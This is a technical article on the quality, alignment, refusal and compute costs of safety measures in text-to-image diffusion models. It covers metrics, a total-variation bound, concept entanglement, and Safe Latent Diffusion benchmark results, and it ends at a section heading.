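# The safety tax in text-to-image generation and the external correction of unsafe images

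## How text-to-image models work and where a safety measure can act

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. These models learn from huge collections of captioned web images, which include pornography, gore and hateful imagery. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that most research on this subject uses, was trained on a dataset of more than 2.32 billion image-caption pairs. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's developers kept the pictures that the dataset's compilers had marked as possibly inappropriate. The model can therefore produce unsafe pictures, sometimes from prompts that contain no objectionable words.

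Developers can suppress unsafe images in several ways, each of which can also affect people who never wanted such images. A measure against nudity may make the model worse at drawing a bedroom, or block a request for a classical painting. The safety tax is the loss of usefulness that a safety measure causes on harmless requests. A harmless request, or benign prompt, is one whose expected image breaks no safety policy.

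### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed to save computing power. It has three parts: an autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoising network. The autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and can turn a latent back into pixels with little visible loss. The model saves computing power by doing all its heavy computation on latents.

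During training, a program takes the latent of a real picture, adds random noise to it and has the denoising network predict that noise. The network's weights change so as to reduce the squared error

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at noise level $t$, and $\tau(y)$ the text encoder's output for the caption $y$. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts a small part of the prediction, and the cycle repeats, typically about 50 times. The autoencoder then decodes the clean latent in a single pass. Early steps fix the composition and later ones the detail, so a safety measure that starts late in the process can change a detail while keeping the layout.

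The prompt enters through the text encoder, which turns it into a series of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version that most experiments use, takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network bring the vectors to the image:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

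The queries $Q$ come from locations in the latent, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's vectors, which have length $d$ after projection. At each location, the model compares the query with every key and mixes the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. This is how "red" can colour one part of a picture and leave another alone. Every prompt passes through the same text encoder and projection matrices, so editing either can affect prompts unrelated to the unsafe content.

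A model trained in this way tends to follow its prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. In training, the program randomly drops the caption from some examples, and the network thereby learns to predict noise both with and without a text. At each step of generation it makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

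$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the sampler ignores the prompt, at $s=1$ it uses the plain conditional prediction, and above 1 it overshoots that prediction in the direction the prompt indicates. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, with $w=s-1$. More guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the technique, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

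The bracketed term in the guidance formula is a direction, and any text can define one. If a user replaces the prediction made without text with one made for "nudity", the sampler moves away from nudity at every step. Users call this a negative prompt, and some safety measures refine it.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, both described in *ConceptAttention* (2025), use a transformer in which text and image attend to each other. They learn by flow matching to predict the velocity along a straight path between picture and noise. Esser, Kulal and colleagues developed the Stable Diffusion 3 version in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) because feeding a fixed text representation one way into the image network proved less than ideal. These newer models have no layers identical to the cross-attention layers that some defences edit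 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which limits how far results on the older model carry over.

### Where a safety measure can act

The earliest a safety measure can act is when developers choose the training data. For Stable Diffusion 2, the developers filtered out sexual images before training the diffusion model, but they used a ready-made text encoder whose training data they had not filtered.

After a model is trained, developers can still change its weights. The best-known approach, concept erasure, edits them so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity. Some methods edit the denoising network, and others edit only the text encoder.

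A safety measure can also act during sampling, without retraining the model. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, adds to the guidance formula a noise prediction for a text that lists unsafe concepts, and steers the image away from that prediction as it forms. The method relies on what the model itself has learned about unsafe content.

Developers can also attach a separately trained module that adds a correction to the base model's noise prediction at each step. The weights of the base model, which is the generator without any safety measure, stay frozen.

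The last two places where a safety measure can act are before and after generation. Before generation, a filter can block the prompt, or a language model can rewrite it. Afterward, a classifier can withhold the image, or an editing program can repair it. Stable Diffusion comes with such a classifier, called the safety checker. Anyone who runs the open model can switch the checker off, and Schramowski and colleagues found that the website Lexica was generating images that the checker would have withheld. Filtering the training data or editing the model's weights is harder for a user to undo.

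Built-in defences change the model's training data or weights, or use the model's own knowledge of unsafe content to steer sampling. External measures leave the base model's weights unchanged and rely on a separate component. That component may simply block unsafe content, but in external rectification, a narrower class of these measures, it corrects the prompt, the generation process or the image.

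Papers differ on which safety measures count as external. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues) uses "external" for plug-in filters on prompts or images. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to its own module, SafePatch, which works alongside the model during generation. In its experiments, it also lists Stable Diffusion 2.1 as an external defence, although that model's developers retrained it on filtered data, and classes Safe Latent Diffusion as internal, although it changes no weights. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by the part they act on, the denoising network or the text encoder. "External" may thus mean acting before, alongside or after the model, and a claim that external methods avoid the safety tax depends on which meaning its author intends.

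### The safety tax and its four forms

Meng and colleagues applied the term "safety tax" to image generation and defined it as the loss of generative quality that defences cause. It resembles the "alignment tax" of language models, the loss of ability that can follow training for safer or more helpful behaviour. This definition leaves out other losses that matter to users. A fuller definition covers four kinds of loss.

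A safety measure can lower image quality. Strong steering during sampling may leave visible artefacts, and a damaged model may produce blurred or distorted objects. A safety measure can also weaken prompt-image alignment, which is how faithfully an image shows what the prompt describes. For the prompt "A small blue book sitting on a large red book", a defended model might produce an attractive image of two books of the same size.

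Over-refusal means blocking a benign prompt or its image as if it were unsafe, which leaves the user with no picture. Stable Diffusion's safety checker has a high false-alarm rate, so Schramowski and colleagues declined to use it for measurement, though they thought it suitable for warning users.

The last form of safety tax is added computation. Ordinary guidance needs two noise predictions per step, while Safe Latent Diffusion needs three, which is 50% more. An attached module adds parameters to the model and computation to every step. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this overhead for SafePatch and call it a deliberate trade-off for preserving quality. A slow module that doesn't degrade any images has no safety tax by their definition, but it does by the wider definition, which includes the extra time and hardware it needs.

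Safety measures differ in which of these side effects they risk. A filter that blocks prompts cannot degrade the pictures it lets through, but it can refuse too many requests. A model with unsafe concepts erased runs as fast as the original and refuses nothing, so any damage appears in its pictures. A study that tests for only one side effect can therefore understate the harm a defence does.

### How researchers score safety

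Nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of images by hand, so most studies rely on automatic detectors. NudeNet finds exposed body parts. The result depends on which parts researchers count and the confidence threshold they set. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as inappropriate. Meng and colleagues added breasts and buttocks, with a confidence threshold of 0.7. Yousaf and colleagues counted a longer list of parts. NudeNet detected 613 of them in images from the undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 279 of those were bellies or armpits.

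NudeNet does not detect violence or hatred. For these, researchers use Q16, a classifier that Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) presented in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. The name refers to a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. Its developers adapted CLIP using 2,941 photographs that 2,716 people had rated on a moral scale. Photographs with an average rating below 2.5 served as examples of inappropriate content, and those above 3.5 as counterexamples. The best version correctly classified 96.3% of the photographs held back for testing. They designed Q16 to flag anything doubtful for a person to check, and it flagged about 40,000 images in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million. Studies of image generators use Q16 without this human check, and its classifications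 reflect the moral views of the people who rated the photographs.

The photographs used to build Q16 include little explicit nudity, so researchers commonly run both detectors and count an image as unsafe if either one flags it. The unsafe rate is the share of images flagged. False alarms can keep this rate above zero even when no image is unsafe. In the Safe Latent Diffusion experiments, the strongest setting still left 9% of images flagged, which Schramowski and colleagues judged roughly equal to the classifier's false alarm rate. Differences between single-digit unsafe rates are therefore hard to distinguish from detector error.

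Li and colleagues observe that Q16-type classifiers struggle with context and let unsafe images through. They also tested several other safety classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught and has a maximum of 1. One of them, Multiheaded, scored 0.942 on its developers' own data, but 0.500 on a second dataset and 0.175 on a third.

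The unsafe rate depends on the prompts as much as on the detectors. I2P (inappropriate image prompts) is a benchmark of 4,703 user-written prompts that tend to produce unsafe images in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues compiled it by searching Lexica, a library of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 26 keywords and collecting the prompts behind up to 250 images for each. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so I2P is a good test of whether a model produces unsafe content that the prompt did not ask for. However, some of the prompts have nothing wrong in them, and Li and colleagues criticise the lack of quality control. The unsafe rate also does not measure whether an image still shows the harmless part of its prompt, so a model that produced a grey square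 for every I2P prompt would get a perfect score.

Researchers test a defence against deliberate attacks by writing adversarial prompts or generating them with an algorithm, since I2P contains no such prompts. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of these prompts that still produce an unsafe image.

### How researchers score usefulness

The most common measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A vision network converts each generated image and each reference photograph into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the generated set $g$ with those of the reference set $r$:

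$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. FID evaluates whole sets of images without using the prompts, so a model could still score well if it drew convincing dogs when asked for cats and convincing cats when asked for dogs. Most safety studies take their reference photographs and benign prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes.

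The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP converts the image and the text into vectors, and the score is their similarity, so higher is better. Because it measures overall similarity, the score changes little when an image gets counts, spatial relations, or which object has which colour wrong. Yousaf and colleagues found that both FID and the CLIP score can hide a decline in these abilities in defended models.

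LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. A lower score means the images are more alike. Meng and colleagues used it to compare generated images with COCO photographs. A generated picture of a kitchen can be good without resembling the photograph that COCO pairs with the caption, and the scores in their experiment differed little, with all eleven systems between 0.7465 and 0.7699.

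Two further tests, TIFA and GenEval, check whether images match the details of their prompts. TIFA covers objects, counts, colours and relations. It has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about six per prompt, which another model answers by looking at the image. The result depends on how well that model interprets images. TIFA's developers used BLIP-2, and Yousaf and colleagues replaced it with the newer Qwen-3-32B. GenEval uses 553 short prompts to test whether the right objects appear in the right number and colour. Neither test measures beauty or realism, and neither can detect a decline on tasks that the base model already fails. Yousaf and colleagues left out GenEval's tasks for position and for matching colours to objects because Stable Diffusion 1.4 does so badly on them.

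None of these scores measures refusals or waiting time. Over-refusal requires a separate test that counts how many benign but risky-looking prompts the system blocks, and computing time has to be measured directly.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any defence should score the same everywhere. It does not.

| Study | Basis of the quality scores | CLIP | FID | Unsafe rate on I2P |
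|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues | 30,000 images, COCO | 0.75 (a distance, lower is better) | 14.43 | 39% |
| Yousaf and colleagues | 10,000 images, COCO prompts | 26.5 | 17.23 | 34.3% (sexual prompts only) |
| Meng and colleagues | COCO 2017 validation set | 31.28 | 25.22 | 27% |

Several differences in setup can produce such gaps. FID tends to rise as the number of images falls, and the COCO 2017 validation set has only 5,000 photographs, so the three FID values are in the order we would expect from sample size alone. FID also depends on the choice of reference photographs and on the network that extracts the features. Esser and colleagues, for instance, computed FID with features from CLIP instead of the usual Inception network.

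The most likely cause of the difference in CLIP score is the version of CLIP. OpenAI released several, which give different scores to the same image and text, and neither Meng and colleagues nor Yousaf and colleagues say which one they used. The prompts can also shift the score. Yousaf and colleagues report 26.5 for the base model on COCO and 0.31, or 31 on the same scale, on a benchmark of compositional prompts. They generated their images with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5, and changing either setting can alter both FID and the CLIP score. The unsafe rates of 39% and 27% both come from Q16 combined with NudeNet, but the two teams counted different body parts.

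The two later studies report CLIP scores for the same unchanged model that differ by 4.78 points. That is more than any defence lowered the score in either study's main comparison, where the largest drop was 2.18 points for Meng and colleagues and 4.2 for Yousaf and colleagues. A reader who compared the base model's score from one paper with a defended model's score from the other could therefore find a large safety tax where there was none, or miss a real one. A comparison is sound only if it is between a defended model and its own base model, within one paper and under one setup.

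## What theory says a safer output must cost

A safety measure can make a model's output safer only by changing it. In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) derive an inequality for the smallest change that a given gain in safety requires. It applies to each prompt separately, and the smallest change is zero for a prompt that never yields unsafe images. So if a defended model gets worse at harmless prompts, something else must be responsible. The usual explanation is concept entanglement, the overlap of unsafe and harmless concepts in a model's internal representations.

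### The total-variation bound

Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt can yield many different pictures. Lee and colleagues therefore treat a model's response to a prompt $c$ as a probability distribution over images. They write $G^*(\cdot\mid c)$ for the base model and $G(\cdot\mid c)$ for the system with a safety measure in place, and compare the two by their total variation distance:

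$$\text{TV}(G,G^*\mid c)=\sup_A\,\lvert G(A\mid c)-G^*(A\mid c)\rvert$$

Here $A$ can be any set of images, such as all pictures that contain a dog. The distance is the largest gap between the two systems' probabilities of producing an image from the same set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the two systems never produce the same picture. It also equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

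A score $U(x)$ between 0 and 1 rates how unsafe an image $x$ is. The unsafety of a prompt, $u(G\mid c)$, is the average score of the images it yields. With a yes-or-no score, this is simply the share of its images that are unsafe. Average unsafety, $\mathcal{U}(G)$, is the mean of $u$ over the prompts that people submit, and average deviation, $\mathcal{A}(G)$, is the mean of the total variation distance over the same prompts. The theorem has a form for single prompts and a form for averages:

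$$u(G\mid c)\ \ge\ u(G^*\mid c)-\text{TV}(G,G^*\mid c)$$

$$\mathcal{U}(G)+\mathcal{A}(G)\ \ge\ \mathcal{U}(G^*)$$

To prove both inequalities, let $A_t$ be the set of images that score at least $t$. The average score of a prompt's images equals $\int_0^1 G(A_t\mid c)\,dt$. At every $t$, the two systems' probabilities for $A_t$ differ by at most the total variation distance, so their average scores differ by at most that distance too. This gives the first inequality, and averaging it over prompts gives the second.

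The argument does not depend on how the model works, which kind of content is unsafe or how the safety measure operates, so the bound applies to both built-in and external defences.

### Where the change has to fall

Suppose 95% of prompts have an unsafety of 0 and the other 5% have an unsafety of 0.6. A developer wants to reduce the unsafety of the risky prompts to 0.1.

| Prompts | Share | Unsafety before | Unsafety after | Smallest possible deviation |
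|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky | 5% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The developer can reach this minimum exactly with a program that inspects each finished picture and replaces five out of every six unsafe ones with safe ones. This moves half of the probability on the risky prompts and none on the harmless ones. In general, bringing a prompt down to a target unsafety $\tau$ requires a deviation of at least $u(G^*\mid c)-\tau$ if the prompt starts above the target, and none otherwise.

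The theorem thus requires change only on risky prompts. The average form can obscure this because it adds up the deviation without showing which prompts it occurs on. Deviation on harmless prompts counts towards the average but doesn't improve safety, because the outputs for those prompts were already safe.

Total variation distance also measures how much the output changes, which is different from how much worse it gets for the user. In the example, the deviation would be 0.5 whether the replacement pictures were grey squares or careful versions of the same scene with the people clothed. A program that altered every pixel by an invisible amount could push the distance close to 1 without making the pictures any worse. So the theorem does not give the size of a safety tax, even on the prompts where it requires a change.

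The result can apply to harmless prompts when the detector is faulty, because the proof works for any score between 0 and 1. If a detector wrongly flags 9% of the safe images for a harmless prompt, a developer who brings the measured unsafe rate for that prompt to zero causes a deviation of at least 0.09, with no gain in actual safety.

### A check against existing defences

Lee and colleagues tested for the trade-off in practice by comparing defences on three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1 and XL). They plotted each defence's unsafe rate on three sets of risky prompts against its distance from the base model. They measured this distance on pictures generated from harmless COCO captions, using a form of FID that takes the base model's own pictures as the reference. The fitted lines sloped downward for all three sets, so defences with lower unsafe rates tended to lie further from the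 base model. Lee and colleagues describe this as consistent with the theorem.

The pattern in the plot is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it. The safety gains are measured on risky prompts, while the distances are measured on captions for which the required deviation is zero or close to it. The theorem would hold just as well if every defence had left the outputs for those captions unchanged. The plot does suggest that many current defences also alter outputs for requests they did not need to change.

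FID is also a rough proxy for total variation distance, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores the prompts, so it can be near zero even when the deviation on every prompt is large. Their plot includes filters that replace blocked pictures with black images, so its horizontal axis mixes over-refusal with damage to the pictures themselves.

The trend has large exceptions, which show that a large shift on harmless captions is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Lee and colleagues also report FID against COCO photographs. Undefended Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 32.34 and an unsafe rate of 36% on I2P. UCE, a method that rewrites the model's cross-attention weights using a formula, raised FID to 46.12 but lowered the unsafe rate only to 30%. Their own method, which rewrites risky prompts and leaves the model unchanged, had an FID of 32.46 and an unsafe rate of 6%.

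### Superposition and entanglement

A plausible cause of the spillover is how neural networks store concepts. Each layer turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions that are all at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than $n$ concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so a network can store many more concepts this way. However, the overlap causes interference, in which one active concept makes others appear slightly active. Networks can tolerate this when each concept occurs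 rarely and few are active at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect by training tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. It kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was absent 90% of the time. The cosine between neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon is 0.31, so a feature at full strength also registers at 31% along each neighbour. They caution that it is very unclear how far such results extend to real networks.

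An illustration with invented numbers shows how overlap could produce a safety tax. Let the direction for nudity be $u=(1,0)$ and the direction for beaches be $b=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their overlap is $u\cdot b=0.6$. A picture of an empty beach has the activation $b$. A defence that deletes everything along the nudity direction changes it to

$$b-(b\cdot u)\,u=(0.6,\,0.8)-0.6\,(1,0)=(0,\,0.8)$$

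The strength of "beach" along $b$ has fallen from 1 to $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. The picture has lost 36% of its beach signal even though it contained no nudity. In general, the loss is the square of the overlap, so if two directions overlap by 0.1, removing one would weaken the other by only 1%. Severe damage should therefore be limited to concepts close to the unsafe one, unless the defence removes many directions at once.

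There is a possible repair. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, subtract only the part of the unsafe direction that is perpendicular to a chosen set of harmless ones. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions, and $d$ is the unsafe direction, the part to subtract is

$$d^*=(I-QQ^{T})\,d$$

In the illustration, $d^*=u-0.6\,b=(0.64,\,-0.48)$. Subtracting any multiple of it leaves the strength of "beach" unchanged. But $d^*$ is only partly aligned with $u$, so the defence has to subtract more of it to remove the same amount of nudity. Shi and colleagues chose a multiple of 3, because smaller values let unsafe content through and larger ones visibly changed the picture's content.

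The repair also fails when there are too many directions to protect. If the example had one more harmless direction, the protected directions would fill the whole plane, so $d^*$ would be zero and there would be nothing to subtract. Superposition means there are more concepts than dimensions, so no defence of this kind can protect all of them. *SPEED* (2025) identifies the practical version of this problem. It edits weights in directions that leave a list of retained concepts unchanged, and those directions become harder to estimate accurately as the list grows.

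### Evidence from diffusion models

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure entanglement in an image generator. Wang and colleagues recorded the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at one layer and one generation step, for prompts whose pictures show a given object. These activations form the object's region. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of that region, slightly thickened, that also lies in the regions of other concepts.

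From this they derive a lower bound on collateral change. Suppose an edited model shows the erased object in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its pictures, whatever the prompt, and let $\gamma$ be the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. Then

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing an object can change as the activation moves. To stop the model from drawing horses, the edit must move every activation in the horse region by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Some donkey prompts have activations in the same region, so they move as well. If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure with no disturbance to other concepts is impossible. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues for a similar conclusion from limited capacity, since the weights that produce the unwanted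 concept also serve other prompts.

Unlike the total-variation theorem, this bound requires substantial assumptions about the network. $L$ has to summarise the whole model, including connections that bypass the layer under study. The proof also needs a regularity condition, because a large share of the horse region's volume could otherwise correspond to a small share of other prompts.

The measurements fit the bound well. Estimated overlap ranged from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs. When STEREO, an aggressive erasure method, removed each target, the activations of related concepts moved by an average of 75.9 for castles and 257.0 for dogs. Across all five targets, the movement was nearly proportional to the overlap. Wang and colleagues also found that none of thirteen methods combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts.

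Two features of the experiment make it weaker evidence about safety. First, four of the five targets were animals with coefficients between 0.77 and 0.89, so the proportionality depends heavily on the fifth, the castle. Second, the related concepts for "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and "mare" alone accounts for 0.78 of the 0.81 overlap measured for "horse". A mare is a horse, so an edit that removes horses should affect mares. Part of the coefficient therefore reflects the target under another name rather than entanglement with something harmless.

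The estimates also vary from model to model. The castle's overlap was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in the larger SDXL. In Flux, which has no comparable cross-attention layer, the researchers' substitute measure was close to 1 even for unrelated concepts, so they could not estimate the overlap. They tested no sexual, violent or otherwise harmful concepts.

Shi and colleagues did study nudity, again in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. They then subtracted the features that respond most strongly to sexual prompts, ran the autoencoder again and measured how much the other features had changed. Most barely changed, but a group of seemingly harmless features changed considerably. This shows that the nudity features are not isolated from the others in the autoencoder.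 It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the activations have only 768 dimensions, so the autoencoder's 3,072 feature directions cannot all be perpendicular.

Their comparison of interventions is more informative. Suppressing the nudity features directly lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 31.34 to 30.87. With the projection that protects the coupled features, the score was 31.33, which suggests that most of the loss had come through those features. But the scores listed for direct suppression are identical to those of a rival method, SNCE, so the two conditions could differ in more than the projection. FID also fell from 16.64 to 1.15, which is even harder to interpret, because a value near 1 is plausible only if the reference is the base model's own pictures, while 16.64 is typical of comparisons with photographs.

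Meng and colleagues go further than this evidence by attributing entanglement in diffusion models to superposition, citing the toy-model work, and concluding that removing harmful concepts inevitably damages harmless ones. Experiments show that representations overlap and that damage grows with the overlap, but the claim that superposition causes the overlap is an inference. Concepts can also overlap because they share content. For example, horses and donkeys both have four legs and a mane, and nudes and swimmers both have bare skin.

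A model with more dimensions would have less need for superposition, but its pictures of swimmers would still share bare skin with its pictures of nudity. One result from Wang and colleagues fits the shared-content explanation at least as well as superposition. When a method called TRUST erased horses, it moved the activations of horse prompts by 15.8 on average, those of related concepts by 8.8 and those of unrelated ones by 3.1. Superposition can pack unrelated concepts together, so on its own it doesn't obviously explain why the damage follows similarity of meaning so closely.

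### The case for selective intervention

Entanglement harms benign prompts only if the defence acts on them. A weight edit affects every generation, so an edit that removes nudity also alters images of empty beaches. A selective system would first decide whether a request needs correction and, if not, return the base model's output. Its deviation on those requests would be zero, however entangled the model is. Removing nudity from a beach scene may still damage the beach, but this harm would be limited to requests that were not benign.

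Wang and colleagues state that their bound covers any mechanism that moves the activations in the target's region, including those that act during generation. The bound doesn't cover a program that only checks the finished picture, because such a program moves no activations. It can block every picture of a horse without changing how the model handles donkeys internally. A program that rewrites only risky prompts, as the method of Lee and colleagues does, leaves the model's response to all other prompts unchanged.

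All of this assumes that the system correctly identifies risky requests. In the earlier example, where 95% of requests are harmless, a system that catches 90% of the risky requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones would correct 4.5% of all requests rightly and 1.9% wrongly. About 30% of its interventions would therefore fall on harmless requests. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, that share would be about 68%. Even a fairly accurate system can make many of its interventions on harmless requests because they are so much more common than risky ones.

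The damage from those errors depends on what the system does next. The tax in image quality and refusals is roughly the false-alarm rate multiplied by the damage each false alarm does. A filter that blocks the picture does the maximum damage each time, whereas a light rewording of the prompt may go unnoticed. External rectification can therefore keep its tax low either by rarely acting on harmless requests or by doing little damage when it does.

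Some errors are unavoidable for any filter. Lee and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the step that proves their theorem: the average of a score between 0 and 1 cannot differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance. Take the filter's probability of raising an alarm as the score. Let $P$ be the distribution of what the filter sees when the outcome is harmless, and $Q$ the distribution when it is unsafe. If $a$ is the false-alarm rate and $m$ the share of unsafe cases the filter misses, then $(1-m)-a\le\text{TV}(P,Q)$, or

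$$m+a\ \ge\ 1-\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the two distributions are 0.9 apart, for instance, no filter can have both a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 5%.

The bound is most severe for filters that check only the prompt. If a prompt yields an unsafe picture 60% of the time, the filter receives the same words whether the picture will be safe or not, so the distance is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 1. The filter can block the prompt and lose all the safe pictures, or allow it and let all the unsafe ones through. A filter that checks the finished picture can tell these cases apart, but only after the system has used the computation to generate it. Even then, some errors are unavoidable if the safety policy depends on something the picture does not show, such as whether the person in it consented.

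## Defences built into the model and their cost on standard benchmarks

Most built-in defences act on every request, so they should also change harmless pictures if unsafe and harmless concepts overlap inside the model. Researchers usually measure this effect by generating pictures from COCO captions with and without the defence, then comparing CLIP scores and FIDs. They developed the original designs between 2022 and 2024, working mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Many methods from 2025 and 2026 refine these designs or adapt them to newer architectures.

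### Steering away from unsafe content during sampling

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from 2022, was designed partly to address over-refusal. CVPR Daily, a conference magazine, reported that the prompt "Asian woman" could make Stable Diffusion's safety checker return a black image. SLD aims to produce an acceptable picture instead.

At each step the model makes a third noise prediction, for a fixed text $c_S$ that lists 20 unsafe concepts, from "hate" to "cruelty". The sampler subtracts a correction $\gamma$ inside the usual guidance formula:

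$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma]$$

$$\gamma=\mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

The weight $\mu$ varies across the latent. At each position, let $d$ be the prediction for the prompt minus the prediction for the unsafe text. Then

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min(1,\;s_S\,|d|) & \text{if } d<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

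Schramowski and colleagues print a maximum in this formula but describe a weight capped at 1, which requires a minimum. The threshold $\lambda$ sets where the correction applies, and the scale $s_S$ sets how quickly it reaches full weight. The correction starts after some warm-up steps, so that the layout can form first, and a momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way.

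These formulas can cause side effects because they include no check for whether the prompt is risky. The condition $d<\lambda$ compares signed numbers, so for a picture of a teapot, the correction switches on wherever the teapot prediction is the lower of the two. Even the weakest setting has $s_S=200$, so the correction reaches full weight once the predictions differ by 0.005.

The strongest setting has $\lambda=1$, $s_S=5000$ and no warm-up, so the correction applies almost everywhere at full weight from the first step. If we ignore momentum, the formula becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)]$, which differs from an ordinary negative prompt only in its first term. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that the two methods also change images by similar amounts.

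They recommended four steering strengths, and comparing them tests whether steering causes the loss of quality. If it does, stronger steering should reduce quality more. The table combines their results with those of Meng and colleagues, who ran all four strengths on COCO captions.

| SLD strength | Warm-up steps | Threshold $\lambda$ | Unsafe rate on I2P (Schramowski and colleagues) | FID (Schramowski and colleagues) | CLIP score (Meng and colleagues) | FID (Meng and colleagues) |
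|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 39% | 14.43 | 31.28 | 25.22 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 | 31.23 | 26.68 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 | 29.92 | 32.75 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 | 29.91 | 33.01 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 | 29.10 | 36.46 |

Every increase in SLD's strength made both FIDs worse and lowered the CLIP score. The base model, captions and scoring stayed the same within each study, so the trend can't be explained by the differences between papers that make other comparisons unreliable. This is good evidence that SLD itself causes the loss, but it doesn't show which setting is responsible, because several change at once.

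The loss grows unevenly. In Meng and colleagues' scores, moving from the weak to the medium setting lowered the CLIP score by 1.31 points and worsened FID by 6.07 points, while moving from medium to strong caused almost no further loss. The weak setting barely affected the CLIP score, but it left three quarters of the unsafe images in place.

Estimates of the effect vary. At maximum strength, Schramowski and colleagues measured a 30% rise in FID, and Meng and colleagues measured a 45% rise. A third team, which built the rival method described next, measured an FID of 25.29 at the same setting, 74% higher than its base model's.

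Schramowski and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures made with and without SLD. At every strength, about 62% to 64% of judgements rated the SLD picture as better or equal in quality. The researchers concluded that users slightly prefer SLD, but this measure counts every tie in SLD's favour, so we would expect a figure somewhat above 50% even if people had no preference. The share was practically the same at weak and maximum strength, which suggests that the rise in FID overstates the loss of quality that people notice.

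### Training the model to avoid a concept

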